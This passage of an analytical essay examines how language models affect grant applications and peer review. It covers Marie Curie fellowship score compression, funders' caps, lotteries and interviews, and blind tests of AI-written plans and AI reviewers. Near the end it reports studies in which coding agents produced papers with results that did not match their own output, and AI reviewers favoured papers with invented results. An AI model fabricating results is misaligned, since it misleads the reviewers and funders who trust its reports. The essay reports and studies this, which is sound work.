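Language models could make the problem worse even if they didn't mislead reviewers. Applicants who use them to make proposals more like past awards may improve their own chances, but the funder receives a narrower range of ideas. Next year's applicants and models would then learn from that narrower set of awards. The evidence so far shows only a small difference in distinctiveness and doesn't show that this cycle has begun.

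### What the data leave out

Qian and colleagues analysed abstracts, which are a small part of an application. The average NIH proposal in Qiu's sample had 8,452 words. With full texts, researchers could measure how much of the rest of the application a model wrote, and check whether assisted proposals had better plans and more preliminary results or just described similar plans more attractively. Researchers can get full texts, as Peng and colleagues did from a university and a foundation.

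Long-run results would help separate conventional projects from strong ones. Researchers could count highly cited papers again after five or ten years and check whether other teams had confirmed the findings. Even then, they would know little about what the rejected proposals might have achieved.

The study also has no review scores or critiques. This is a serious gap at NIH, where institute staff make the final choice and may prefer assisted proposals for different reasons than the panel does. Separate scores for the research plan and the applicant would help identify the source of the advantage, and the critiques would show whether reviewers praised clarity, feasibility or something else.

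Only random assignment can show whether the machine text itself causes the advantage. A funder could offer a model's help to a random half of applicants who already had complete drafts, then compare the two groups' results. It would need about 1,750 proposals in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise in the funding rate from 21.3% to 25.3%. If it compared scores instead, it would need about 900 in each group to detect the equivalent shift of 0.13 standard deviations.

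## Marie Curie fellowships: crowded top scores and how funders have responded

Qian and colleagues could see which US proposals won funding but not how panels had scored them. The European Union publishes the spread of scores for one of its most popular schemes, the Marie Skłodowska-Curie postdoctoral fellowships. These pay researchers with up to eight years' experience since their doctorate to work in another country. In the 2025 call, scores rose so much that a physicist could score 96 out of 100 and still not get funded.

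Reviewers judge each proposal on the excellence of the research and training (50% of the score), its impact (30%) and the plan for carrying it out (20%). A proposal needs at least 70 points to be eligible for funding. Each of the eight panels covers one broad field, ranks its own proposals and gets a budget based on how many it receives. NKS MSC, Germany's advice office for the programme, reports the figures below in *Auswertung des Bewerbungsaufrufs HE-MSCA-Postdoctoral Fellowships (PF)-2025* and in its report on the previous call, *Auswertung des Bewerbungsaufrufs HE-MSCA-Postdoctoral Fellowships (PF)-2024*.

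| | 2024 call | 2025 call |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals submitted | 10,360 | 17,066 |
| Proposals evaluated | 10,212 | 16,836 |
| Scores below 70 | 2,219 (21.7%) | 1,000 (5.9%) |
| Awards | 1,696 | 1,610 |
| Success rate | 16.6% | 9.6% |

### A cut-off of 97

Bulla and Mikula (2026), in *When AI turns grant evaluation into a lottery*, describe the change as unprecedented *score compression*, the crowding of scores into a narrow band near the top of the scale. They report that about 5% of proposals scored below 70, compared with about 20% in previous years. In their view, AI-assisted writing has separated a proposal's form from its scientific substance. They conclude that funders should stop trying to rank proposals finely and consider lotteries instead. Munger writes in *Jubilee for Dysfunctional Institutions* that Bulla and Mikula's data show a very consistent pattern of scores from 2018 to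 2024 and then a jump in a single year.

Scores in physics rose sharply. European Commission figures show that the share of proposals to the main physics panel scoring 90 or more grew from 18.5% in 2019 to 51.5% in 2025, while the funding cut-off rose from 91.4 to 97. Most of the rise in the cut-off came from higher scores, not from tougher competition. The score needed to rank in the top 18.5%, which doesn't depend on the number of awards, rose from 90 to about 95.5 over the same period.

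Very small score differences now decide who wins. In physics, 161 proposals scored 97 or more for 155 awards, and another 87 missed the cut-off by a point or less. Across all eight panels for fellowships within Europe, about 2,900 proposals scored at least 95, twice the number of awards. Science|Business' *“Coin toss” competition for prestigious EU grants leaves many excellent projects unfunded* quotes applicants who compared the result to chance. Economics is a partial exception, since only 23% of its proposals reached 90 and 15% fell below 70.

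### When crowding makes a ranking worse

Crowded scores are a problem if the real differences between proposals shrink while reviewers' errors stay the same size. The reliability of a score is

reliability = true variance / (true variance + noise variance)

A "true" score is the average that a very large number of reviewers would give, including any mistakes they all share. Suppose noise has a standard deviation of 4 points and true scores have a standard deviation of 8. Reliability is then 64 / (64 + 16), or 0.8. If the standard deviation of true scores shrinks to 4 points, reliability falls to 16 / (16 + 16), or 0.5.

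The last column of the table shows the share of awards that two independent panels would have in common if each funded its top 10% and scores followed bell curves. Panels that chose at random would have 10% of their awards in common.

| Spread of true scores | Reviewer noise | Reliability | Awards in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 points | 4 points | 0.8 | 56% |
| 4 points | 4 points | 0.5 | 32% |
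| 4 points | 2 points | 0.8 | 56% |

In the bottom row, noise has shrunk along with the true differences, so the ranking is as good as before. This could have happened in the 2025 call, because reviewers who give most proposals between 85 and 98 have little room to disagree. Crowding alone doesn't prove that selection for the fellowships has become random. But the situation in the middle row is a realistic danger, as the close but unreliable scores at Norway's Dam Foundation suggest.

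The Commission's tables give only the total spread of scores, which combines true differences between proposals with noise. To find out which row applies, the Commission could have a second set of reviewers score a few hundred of the same proposals. To show a decline, it would also need a similar test from an earlier year, since panels disagreed a good deal even before language models.

### Better projects or better text?

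Stronger new applicants can explain only part of the change in scores. The Commission attributes the extra applications to researchers based outside the EU, some of whom may have been unusually strong. But if all 6,624 additional proposals had scored at least 70 and nothing else had changed since 2024, there would still have been 2,219 scores below 70, or 13% of the 2025 total. Instead, the number of scores below 70 fell by more than half. Unless weaker applicants stayed away in a record year, either their proposals got better in reviewers' eyes or reviewers became more generous.

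Many of the weaknesses that reviewers mention most often, as listed by NKS MSC, are omissions that a language model could have helped to fix. Reviewers complain of missing plans for sharing data, too little detail about training in general skills, communication plans that treat every audience alike, and no explanation of why gender is irrelevant to the research. A model can write a competent paragraph on each of these in minutes. This would help weak proposals most, because strong ones already covered these points, so scores would bunch together even if the research ideas differed as much as ever.

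Some of the improvement may be real. A researcher who uses a model to find flaws in a method, and then fixes them, has a better project. A model can also help with unoriginal objectives and unclear methods, which reviewers criticise. But nobody can tell from the scores whether a proposal has improved in these ways or is just better presented.

Reviewers' use of language models may also have raised scores. Model-assisted reviews at ICLR gave higher scores, so if many fellowship reviewers started using models in 2025, scores could have risen in every panel at once. There is no public evidence that they did, but the effect would be hard to distinguish from an improvement in the proposals.

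The timing is the hardest fact to explain if AI raised the scores. In *LLM-assisted proposal writing in competitive R&D funding*, Santoleri, Rentocchini and Lelli (2026) studied companies' applications to Horizon Europe, the EU research programme that includes the fellowships, and found that about 40% of abstracts contained text modified by a language model by the end of 2024. If postdocs were using models that much, their scores should have started to rise before 2025. Better models could explain the delay. Bulla and Mikula emphasise rapid adoption by institutions, which could also explain it, because a university grants office can help hundreds of applicants at once.

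Santoleri and colleagues also found that companies whose proposals relied heavily on model-written text got lower scores and less funding, while lighter use made little difference. They found no sign that adopting a model made results worse when they compared repeated submissions of the same proposals. Overall, they found no clear evidence that the writing itself changed reviewers' decisions, which counts against the idea that machine-assisted text reliably wins reviewers over. But their data end in 2024, when fellowship scores had not moved either, so they cannot rule out an effect from 2025 tools.

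The Commission could test whether reviewers have become more generous by mixing some 2023 proposals with new ones and hiding the year. If the old proposals got their original scores again, that would suggest the new ones do look better to reviewers. The Commission could then remove the sections that a model can easily fill in and have reviewers score only the aims, methods and preliminary results. If the improvement disappeared, it was mostly in the text. Outsiders have less data, because the published list names only the winners. AsktheEU, a website for requesting EU documents, lists a request for data on all 16,836 evaluated proposals.

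### Why funders receive more applications

Geraint Rees and James Wilsdon collected application numbers from 12 funders in six countries for a comment in *Nature*. Applications rose 17% between 2022 and 2024 and 57% between 2022 and 2025, according to *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?*, a summary from the Research on Research Institute (RoRI), which Wilsdon directs. This means they rose by about a third in the last year. The increase since 2022 ranged from 14% for the British Academy's postdoctoral fellowships to 142% for the Marie Curie fellowships.

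Wilsdon thinks AI is probably responsible for a significant part of this. The Nature comment, as quoted in Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* (2026), is more cautious and calls the link "not yet possible to pinpoint". Future Campus' *Research Grant System Teeters on the Cusp of an AI Hellscape* (2026) gives an example of how AI could contribute. In it, an Australian researcher describes giving a model the title and aim of a failed application. The first draft took only about twenty more prompts, and the researcher thought it could win funding with some polishing.

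The rise in applications had other causes too. Applications for the Marie Curie fellowships had already risen by 29% in 2024, the year the United Kingdom joined the programme, according to the European Commission's *MSCA Postdoctoral Fellowships 2024 receives record number of 10,360 proposals* (2024). In 2025, Science|Business' *Success rates for Marie Skłodowska-Curie Actions are set to dip below 10%* pointed to cuts and immigration restrictions in the US and to the EU's Choose Europe campaign, which advertised the fellowships to researchers abroad. But Times Higher Education's *‘Brutal’ success rate for European postdoctoral fellowships* reports only 998 applications from researchers based in the US. Even if none of those researchers would have applied the year before, their applications make up just 15% of the increase.

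Applications can also increase because money is short. Chemistry World's *UKRI opens up grant proposal data to explore using AI* reports that applications to UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's main public research funder, rose by more than 80% in seven years while the number of awards halved. DrugMonkey expects NIH's success rate to be low again in fiscal 2026, partly because many applicants who scored well in 2025 received no funding and have reapplied.

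A researcher has to apply about 6 times on average to win one grant at a success rate of 16.6%, and more than 10 times at 9.6%. By making writing easier, language models let researchers submit these extra applications, and each one lowers the success rate further. Reviewers have to read the applications whatever caused the growth, and funders can't tell from application counts how much of it is due to language models.

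### Limits on who may apply

NIH (2025) cites evidence that AI tools had let some lead researchers submit more than 40 applications in one round. Since September 2025 it has accepted at most six applications a year from each lead researcher, not counting training and conference grants. This prevents mass submission, but NIH's *Apply Responsibly* (2025) says that only 1.3% of applicants submitted more than six in 2024. If each of them had submitted ten and everyone else only one, the cap would have removed less than 5% of applications. The cap mainly burdens people who lead many collaborations, because applications with several lead researchers also count toward it.

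The same NIH policy excludes applications "substantially developed by AI". NIH uses detection software and, if it finds such text after an award, can withhold money, end the grant and refer the case for a misconduct investigation. Rees and Wilsdon consider bans like this unenforceable. Such bans could also lead to false accusations, up to 350 in a round of 35,000 applications if software wrongly flagged 1% of the honest ones.

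A panel that could perfectly detect text written by a language model would still learn little about a proposal's quality. A researcher can take a whole plan from a model and rewrite it in their own words, and someone with an original project may have used a model for most of the prose. The rule may still discourage careless applications, which would save reviewers some time.

The European Research Council (ERC), which funds research proposed by scientists themselves, tried to make unsuccessful applicants wait longer before reapplying. According to Science|Business' *European Research Council reversal follows a backlash against new measures*, the number of proposals to many of its calls was growing by more than 30% a year, and some panels that used to assess 50 to 150 proposals had more than 250. The panels meet for a week, so if they worked five eight-hour days, they could spend less than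 ten minutes on each of 250 proposals.

In a letter of 16 April 2026, the ERC (2026) said that urging applicants to hold back had limited effect, and it extended each of its waiting periods by a year. The extension also covered people who had applied under the old rules. According to The Transmitter's *European Research Council backtracks on stricter grant resubmission rules*, more than 1,000 scientists signed an open letter against the change. On 29 April the ERC (2026) dropped the extension for four schemes and kept wider restrictions only for Synergy grants, which go to small groups of researchers.

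The older waiting periods remain. Applicants who get a C in the first stage must skip two annual calls, and those who get a B must skip one. UKRO's *ERC announces changes in its 2027 Work Programme* adds that each applicant may submit only one proposal in the 2027 programme.

Waiting periods make some use of panels' earlier grades by keeping out the proposals that scored worst. But this works only if the grades are reliable. If two panels' scores have a correlation of 0.8, a fifth of the proposals in one panel's bottom half would be in the other's top half. At a correlation of 0.5, a third would. Delay can also ruin a good project. Munger applied to the ERC in October 2024 to study political influencers on video platforms, and thinks the proposal would be badly out of date by the time the longer ban expired.

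A waiting period tied to a fixed score also has less effect as scores rise, because fewer proposals fall below the threshold. Digital AI Finance's *MSCA DN / RAISE DN Evaluation Criteria Analysis* says that the EU's doctoral networks, a related scheme, bar proposals that score below 80 from returning the next year. In the 2025 fellowship call, the same rule would have barred only 13% of physics proposals.

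### Getting through the pile

UKRI has adopted eight measures from October 2026, most of which deal with the volume of applications. It will work with universities to limit applications to popular calls, so universities will have to choose among their own researchers. It will also put more of its money for government priorities into larger and longer awards, give programme directors more freedom over how to assess proposals, and try out scoring that weighs excellence against a call's strategic aims.

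It is also testing triage by its own staff, who would reject weak applications before experts read them. This saves expert time only if staff can recognise weak applications, and language models remove many of the faults that identify them. Experts can still turn down a poor proposal that staff let through, but they can't rescue a good one that staff reject because they never see it.

AI could do some of this sorting, although *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.22 between models' and experts' scores in a small sample of fellowship applications. UKRI plans to compare AI assessments of past applications with the decisions its panels made. A close match would show that AI could do the panels' work more cheaply, but not that either had picked the best research.

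In distributed peer review, applicants review one another's proposals. UKRI is expanding its use after trials it calls promising. The number of reviewers grows with the number of applications, and the reviewing means that every applicant once again has to put in several hours of work. That should discourage people from sending in proposals they wrote in an afternoon.

The method also makes it easier to get more opinions on each proposal. If one reviewer's score has a reliability of 0.3, the average of three scores has a reliability of 0.56, and the average of eight has 0.77. But applicants have a reason to mark down their competitors, and busy ones may have a language model do the review. Adding reviewers also doesn't correct errors they all share.

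### Evidence that is harder to write

Interviews can give panels information that the text no longer provides. UKRI will use them, or other in-person checks, for higher-risk awards where it wants more assurance. An applicant who has thought a project through can usually explain what they would do if the first experiment failed, while one who got the plan from a model has to learn it well enough to answer, and by then may be fairly capable of carrying it out. Interviews therefore restore some of the difference in effort that makes a signal informative in Spence's theory.

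Interviews take a lot of time, though. Having three people interview each of the 2,900 or so Marie Curie applicants who scored 95 or more in the European panels for half an hour would take about 4,400 person-hours. A funder would probably have to reserve interviews for the largest grants or for applicants near the cut-off. Interviewers may also favour confident speakers, which would hurt some of the researchers working in a second language whom language models had helped with their written applications. UKRI's measures are too new to have results.

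Rees and Wilsdon would rather shift attention from the written proposal to the researchers, their team and their past and current work. They suggest using AI to summarise each candidate's publications, collaborations and methods, and to check whether the record supports the claims in the application. Even if an applicant uses a language model to exaggerate their career, a funder can look up which projects they finished.

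A record is better evidence about the applicant than about the new idea. Funders that relied only on records would lose the extra information that Li and Agha found in panel scores.

Relying on track records would also hurt newcomers. RoRI warns that it could concentrate money on people who have already succeeded, and the experiment with Smith's and Inoua's names pointed to the same danger. Track records are a particularly poor fit for the Marie Curie fellowships, the scheme with the most crowded scores, because the fellows are early in their careers.

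### Giving up on a fine ranking

Funders can stop asking panels to rank the best proposals if panels cannot do so reliably. NIH's August 2026 proposal would do this by reporting only broad categories, such as the top quarter. NIH also argues that an average can hide disagreement, since a panel whose reviewers give 3, 3 and 3 may reach the same final score as one whose reviewers give 1, 3 and 6. Comments on the proposal closed on 13 October.

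Panels would still score applications and NIH would still average the scores, but the people who choose the winners would no longer see those averages. The Society for Neuroscience (2026) objects that scores can still distinguish the top of the list from the bottom, even if they may not distinguish two neighbouring applications. It also fears that administrators' priorities would count for more. At a success rate of 13%, about half of the top quarter could win funding, and staff would have to choose within that quarter without knowing which applications the panel rated highest.

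Because scores are noisy, a one-point difference shouldn't be decisive. That isn't evidence that NIH staff can choose better, although they would still have the critiques and the assigned reviewers' scores on individual criteria. DrugMonkey suspects that selection in fiscal 2026 has already worked much like the proposal. Few applications from one of the rounds DrugMonkey helped review have been funded, even though DrugMonkey recalls that many scored in the best 10%.

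A partial lottery also gives up the fine ranking. Reviewers remove the weaker proposals, and the funder draws winners at random from the rest. The Swiss National Science Foundation has tried this, according to SwissCore's *Impact of the use of LLMs in proposal writing*. The main advantage is that reviewers no longer spend hours deciding between a 96 and a 97.

How much a lottery lowers the quality of funded proposals depends on how much the proposals differ and how reliably the panel scores them. Suppose a funder can support 10% of proposals and draws them at random from the top 20% instead of taking the top 10%. If true scores have a spread of 8 points and the panel's scores have a reliability of 0.8, the winners' average true score falls by about 2.5 points. With a spread of 4 points and a reliability of 0.5, it falls by only about 1 point. The loss is therefore smallest when true differences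 are small, but a lottery still discards a little of the panel's information.

In *Lottery proposals*, Nauta (2026) argues that science suffers when funders discourage expert judgment, and illustrates this with a spoof proposal for chips that run on "coherent compassion waves". Experts would reject that proposal before the draw. The objection is stronger for proposals that sound sensible but aren't, because they may pass the first screening and nobody will review them again. Munger argues that people who think they are in a lottery will also try to improve their odds by submitting more applications. A funder that uses a lottery therefore probably needs to limit applications.

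A lottery could eventually show whether reviewers' scores predict the quality of the research, though it gives reviewers no new information about the proposals. Chance would decide which proposals in the draw got funded. If the funder kept the scores, it could check whether higher-scoring winners produced better research. It could also compare winners and losers with the same score to see what difference the money made.

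## Blind tests: human and AI reviewers score machine-written text

Funding rates and fellowship scores describe large groups of applications, and outsiders can only estimate which ones a language model helped write. In a blind test, the researchers know whether a person or a machine wrote each text, but the reviewers do not. Human reviewers have mostly scored machine-written and human-written texts about the same, while AI reviewers tend to prefer the machine-written ones.

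### Eight physics projects, 32 plans

*AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II*, by Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues, used eight projects that experts had devised without AI. For each project, the expert supplied a title, a paragraph of background and a goal. A graduate student or postdoc who worked on the topic then wrote a one-page plan. A student from outside the topic gave the same material to ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek in mid-2025 and kept the first answer from each. This produced 8 human plans and 24 AI plans, all in the same format, with fewer than 300 words on methods.

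Four faculty members and senior postdocs read all 32 plans. They guessed whether a human or an AI had written each one, then scored it from 1 to 5 on four criteria. Two newer models, Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT Pro 5.5, did the same. The table shows the average scores from each group of reviewers.

| Criterion | Human reviewers: human plans | Human reviewers: AI plans | AI reviewers: human plans | AI reviewers: AI plans |
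|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity and structure | 3.69 | 3.77 | 3.75 | 4.92 |
| Suitable methods | 3.72 | 3.46 | 3.94 | 4.60 |
| Resources and tools | 3.38 | 3.55 | 3.19 | 4.35 |
| Feasibility and risk | 3.31 | 3.24 | 3.25 | 3.88 |
| Overall | 3.52 | 3.51 | 3.53 | 4.44 |

Human reviewers rated a plan that an outsider got from a single prompt as highly as one by someone who had researched the topic. In Spence's terms, knowing the subject no longer made a competent-looking plan easier to produce. The outsiders did have help from an expert, who had already chosen the question and explained why it mattered.

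With only eight human plans, the equal averages are imprecise. A rough calculation from the published spread of scores gives a margin of error of about half a point either way. That is nearly one standard deviation of the human plans' scores, so a larger study could find a clear difference.

Results also varied between projects, which the averages don't show. The human reviewers preferred the human plan in five of the eight projects, and the AI plans did best where the human plan was thin. Liu and colleagues report a correlation of −0.95 between the human plan's score and the AI plans' advantage over it. Most of this correlation comes from how the advantage is calculated, as the AI score minus the human score. Given the spread of the scores, the correlation would be about −0.9 even if the two scores were unrelated.

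The four human reviewers also co-wrote the study. They knew its purpose and guessed each plan's origin before scoring it, so their feelings about AI could have affected the scores in either direction. ChatGPT had also corrected the spelling and grammar of the human plans. This made the comparison of content fairer, but the reviewers never saw unaided human writing. A one-page plan also omits much of what a grant panel would use, such as preliminary data and the team's record.

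### Can reviewers tell who wrote it?

The human reviewers correctly identified 79% of the AI plans and 72% of the human ones. Individual reviewers' accuracy ranged from 59% to 88%. They suspected AI when a plan looked too tidy, cited nothing or had a timetable in round numbers, and they took specific citations and specialist slang as signs of a person. But reviewers often interpreted the same feature in opposite ways. One reviewer guessed "AI" for a plan because they had "already selected two humans".

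A panel could not safely penalise applicants on this basis. If a model wrote 20 of 100 proposals, reviewers with the same accuracy would flag about 16 of those 20, along with 22 of the 80 that people wrote. More than half of the flagged proposals would therefore be written by people.

Both AI reviewers identified all 32 plans correctly. They used much the same clues as the humans but applied them consistently. Liu and colleagues warn against treating this as proof of reliable detection because the sample was small. The AI plans were also unedited first answers, and an applicant could easily add a citation or change a round number.

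### Abstracts that people edited for money

Most people who write with a model revise what it gives them. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* reports a randomised trial of this kind of revision, based on 45 computer-science papers published in 2024. The researchers had GPT-4o write a new abstract for each paper. They then paid 297 people with a background in computing to edit either the published abstracts or the AI versions, and told half of them which version they had.

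Each person edited three abstracts, for a total of 891. Three reviewers, from a pool of 159, compared each edited abstract with the published one without knowing who had written the starting text. The editors earned $15, plus another $15 if one of their abstracts, chosen at random, won over at least two of its three reviewers.

| Starting text | Was the editor told its source? | Average edit (characters) | Accepted |
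|---|---|---|---|
| Human | No | 310 | 73.0% |
| Human | Yes | 248 | 73.6% |
| AI | No | 245 | 70.6% |
| AI | Yes | 210 | 77.3% |

Acceptance rates for human and AI abstracts showed no detectable difference. With the rows combined, the rates were 73.3% for human abstracts and 73.9% for AI ones, with a margin of error of about 6 points. This is stronger evidence of equal scores than eight physics plans provide.

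More heavily edited abstracts were more likely to be accepted, but this does not show that editing helped. The editors decided how much to change, and the most careful ones may also have been the best writers. The scoring rule may have contributed too. Reviewers used a scale from 0 to 100, where 50 meant the two abstracts were equally good, and only a score above 50 counted as acceptance. If an editor left a published abstract unchanged, a reviewer who correctly scored the two versions as equal was therefore rejecting it.

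In the table, more editing doesn't consistently go with better results, either. Editors who knew they had an AI abstract changed less of it than those who didn't know, and their abstracts did slightly better, although that difference could be due to chance. Experience seemed to affect what editors noticed. When nobody knew the source, editors with doctorates changed the AI abstracts more than the human ones, while editors with less training changed the human ones more.

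All 45 papers had already passed review at leading conferences, and the reviewers judged only whether an abstract represented its paper well. The trial shows that a model can describe good research about as well as its authors can, but it could not test whether a model's description would make weak research look good.

### A machine-written paper passes review

A more ambitious test took place at an ICLR 2025 workshop. Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) describes how the company's system, The AI Scientist-v2, produced whole papers from a broad topic. It chose the hypothesis, wrote and ran the code, drew the figures and wrote the text. Sakana's researchers submitted the three papers they thought best, without editing them. The organisers had agreed to this and told reviewers that 3 of the 43 submissions came from an AI, but not which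 ones.

One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6, enough to pass the average acceptance threshold. The other two fell short. Sakana withdrew the successful paper, as it had agreed in advance, before the final check, when the organisers could still have rejected it.

The workshop's standard for acceptance was fairly low. Workshops like it accept 60 to 70% of submissions, compared with 20 to 30% at the main conferences. This workshop also welcomed negative results, and the paper reported one. Sakana's own researchers reviewed all three papers and decided none was good enough for the main conference. Among other mistakes, the system had credited a well-known type of neural network to the wrong author.

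One success in three attempts is also weak evidence about the system's typical work. If each paper had only a 30% chance of passing, at least one of the three would pass 66% of the time.

The company Intology has since reported, in an announcement reposted by Ray's Curation (2025), that its system Zochi had a paper accepted for the main proceedings of ACL, a leading conference on language technology that takes about 20% of submissions. In March 2026 *Nature* published the work on The AI Scientist as *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*. Raffel, in *Three Machine Learning Publication Venues for the Research Agent Era*, describes getting a plausible submission from a coding agent in a few hours, from little more than a few earlier papers and a generic outline of the research process. Raffel also sees AI's influence in the number of NeurIPS submissions, which nearly doubled from the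 previous year to about 40,000 in 2026.

### What equal scores mean

If a machine-written text scores as well as a human one, the work behind it may be just as good, or the reviewers may be unable to see the difference from the text. In the earlier model, where presentation counts half as much as quality, a submission one standard deviation worse in quality and two better in presentation gets the same score.

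The scores for the physics plans hint at such a trade-off. Human reviewers rated the AI plans slightly higher on clarity and resources, and slightly lower on methods. The differences are too small to rely on, and nobody carried out these plans, though researchers have carried out some other AI-generated ideas.

*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex and Kimi Code, running models from early 2026 or before. The agents produced 117 computer-science papers for about $9 each. An AI reviewer that saw only the manuscripts gave Claude Code's papers an average of 5.45 out of 10. It gave human submissions to ICLR 2025 an average of 5.42, after adjustment for the conference's acceptance rate.

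The researchers then had the three agents review all 117 papers again with access to the code and logs. The average score for Claude Code's papers fell by 0.85 points and the average for Codex's by 0.42. Two of the researchers inspected each paper by hand. They found reported results that did not match the agent's own output in 31% of Claude Code's papers, 5% of Codex's and 77% of Kimi Code's. They judged that none of the 117 papers met the standard of a top conference.

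The manuscript-only reviewer ranked Kimi Code last, so its scores had some value. But it ranked Claude Code above Codex, whose reported results were far more trustworthy. It could not tell this without the files.

Zhang and colleagues did not inspect the human papers in the same way, so we don't know how many points those would have lost. Some human papers also contain results that their code does not support. Still, the experiment shows that a text-only score can miss fabricated results, which suggests that conferences should give reviewers the code and logs. Grant panels can't check code and logs for research that has not started, but they could ask for the data behind an applicant's preliminary results.

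### AI reviewers and papers with invented results

AI reviewers could do much of a panel's work. In the physics experiment, however, they scored the AI plans almost a point higher than the human ones and preferred them in all eight projects, even though they recognised every AI plan as AI-written.

Recognising a plan as AI-written does not explain this preference, which remained when ChatGPT scored the plans before guessing their authors. A smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, failed to recognise a third of the AI plans as AI-written but still scored them about half a point higher. Bias toward a model's own family does not explain the preference either, since Claude Opus 4.8 gave its highest scores to ChatGPT's plans. The gap was widest for clarity and for resources and tools, where a tidy structure and a long list of tools help most.

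The experiment can't show that the AI reviewers were wrong, because nobody knows which plans were better. *LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) offers a clearer case. The researchers matched 100 real ICLR submissions with 100 machine-written papers on the same topics. To save money, they had their system make up results instead of running the experiments, and they capped the claimed improvements at the level reported in the matching human paper.

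Three AI reviewers each gave the invented papers higher average scores than the real ones, by 0.14 to 0.33 points out of 10. GPT-5.5 accepted 56% of the invented papers and 47% of the real ones. The rates were 71% and 49% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and 71% and 47% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

It is less certain that people would have done better. Li and colleagues took the 15 pairs in which the AI reviewers most favoured the machine-written paper and asked people trained in computer science to choose between the papers blind. The participants preferred the human paper in 17 of 30 judgments and the machine-written one in 10. That split could easily be due to chance, and human reviewers, like the AI reviewers, could not have known from the text that the results were invented.

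### When only the wording changes

Researchers have also tested AI reviewers by changing only a paper's presentation, as Feld's team did with human reviewers. When Li and colleagues had a model polish human-written papers while preserving their content, the average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94, just below the acceptance threshold of 6.

The experiment by Macharla Vasu and colleagues shows that confident or cautious wording can change an AI reviewer's decision. One of their six AI reviewers, Claude Sonnet 4.6, accepted only the confident version of 21.0% of the papers and only the cautious version of 2.8%. Some of these differences are random, since an AI reviewer can score the same paper differently on different runs, but random differences should favor each version equally often.

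Feld's editing experiment left open whether better wording reveals merit or merely pleases the reader. The results from Macharla Vasu and colleagues also help answer that question. They analyzed accepted and rejected ICLR papers separately, and nearly all the AI reviewers preferred the confident version even among the rejected papers, so the reviewers were probably rewarding the tone itself.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 preferred confident wording more strongly than the other five reviewers did. It also agreed most with ICLR's human reviewers, and by the study's measure it agreed with them more than they agreed with one another. A conference that chose its AI reviewer by agreement with human reviewers would therefore have chosen the one with the strongest preference for confident wording.

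AI reviewers can also overlook bad presentation. Thorne and colleagues planted 42 kinds of flaw in six British grant proposals and the funding calls they answered, then had a small open-weight model review them in three ways. The reviews caught only 21% of the flaws overall and 6% of those that made a proposal less clear. None of the reviews flagged the abbreviations whose explanations the researchers had removed, although experienced human reviewers had complained about unexplained abbreviations in the original proposals. The model probably worked out what they meant. Litvak's results with psychology papers suggest that a stronger model would do better, but it might be even more inclined to fill in gaps without mentioning them.

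One of the three methods had the model play five reviewers with different priorities and then combine their opinions. It caught no more flaws than a single reading, and its scores were no more consistent from one run to the next. Five versions of one model mostly miss the same flaws, so combining their opinions helps little. Reviewing the proposal section by section caught more flaws and raised the reliability of repeated scores from 0.14 to 0.50.

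AI reviewers may also be biased against certain subjects. Li and colleagues paired papers about the risks and failures of AI models with papers that proposed new methods and had received the same scores from human reviewers. All three AI reviewers rated the papers about risks and failures 0.31 to 0.48 points lower. A funder that relied on such reviewers would tend to discourage research that looks for problems.

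### Reviews that a model wrote

Many reviewers already have a model write their reviews. Pangram, a company that sells AI-detection software, estimated that 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026, or 15,899, were entirely AI-generated, and that more than half involved AI in some way. It analysed them after Graham Neubig, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, became suspicious of reviews of his own paper and asked for help online, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025). Each paper had about four reviews, so if the AI-generated ones were distributed randomly, around 60% of papers got at least one.

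Pangram has a commercial interest in the subject, but when it ran its detector on reviews from 2022, before ChatGPT, the detector labeled none of them fully AI-generated. The true share could be higher than 21%, since *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows* notes that the detector seems to have missed some obvious cases. Authors appeared less likely than reviewers to rely on AI completely. According to figures Downes quotes from the same analysis, 1% of submitted manuscripts were fully AI-generated, and in another 9% more than half of the text was.

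Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of large language models on peer review opinions*, examined 188,198 reviews from ICLR and NeurIPS. Reviews that showed signs of a model's help gave more space to summarising the paper and less to its originality. Wu and colleagues also cite an earlier study of ICLR 2024, which found that at least 15.8% of reviews were AI-assisted and that these tended to score papers higher.

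At real conferences, the preference for machine-written text looks much weaker than in the physics experiment. Sharma's figures for ICLR 2025 imply that AI-assisted reviews favoured assisted papers over unassisted ones by only about 0.1 points on a ten-point scale. Many of those reviewers probably chose the score themselves and used a model only to write the comments. The preference could grow if more reviewers let the model choose the score too.

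Funders are restricting reviewers' use of AI. Liu and colleagues note that NSF bars reviewers from uploading proposals to AI tools it has not approved, and that the ERC does not let them delegate their judgment. By contrast, a NeurIPS (2026) workshop page mentions an official experiment with AI-assisted reviewing at the main conference and a separate new conference where AI agents do all the reviewing.

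Anyone who wants to use AI reviewers has to decide what to test them against. Sakana AI reports that its automated reviewer predicts conference decisions with a balanced accuracy of 69%, about as well as human reviewers do. An AI reviewer that repeats a panel's mistake is scored as correct in this test, as it would be in UKRI's planned trial.

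## Research ideas scored before and after they were carried out

Nobody carried out the physics plans from the blind test, so their equal scores could not be checked against results. Two linked studies from Stanford University made that comparison for other proposals. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, had experts score research proposals written by people and by a language model. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, then had researchers carry out 43 of the proposals and new reviewers score the results. The AI ideas scored clearly higher than the human ideas as proposals, but lost that lead after they were carried out.

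### A panel that preferred the AI's ideas

All the proposals were for new ways of prompting language models, work that needs little computing equipment. Forty-nine researchers who work on language technology wrote one proposal each, spending an average of 5.5 hours. Each earned $300, with a $1,000 bonus for the best five. Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced 4,000 rough ideas on each of seven topics, only about 200 of them distinct per topic, and then ranked them. The study used the model's top choices and a second set that the first author picked by hand from the model's output.

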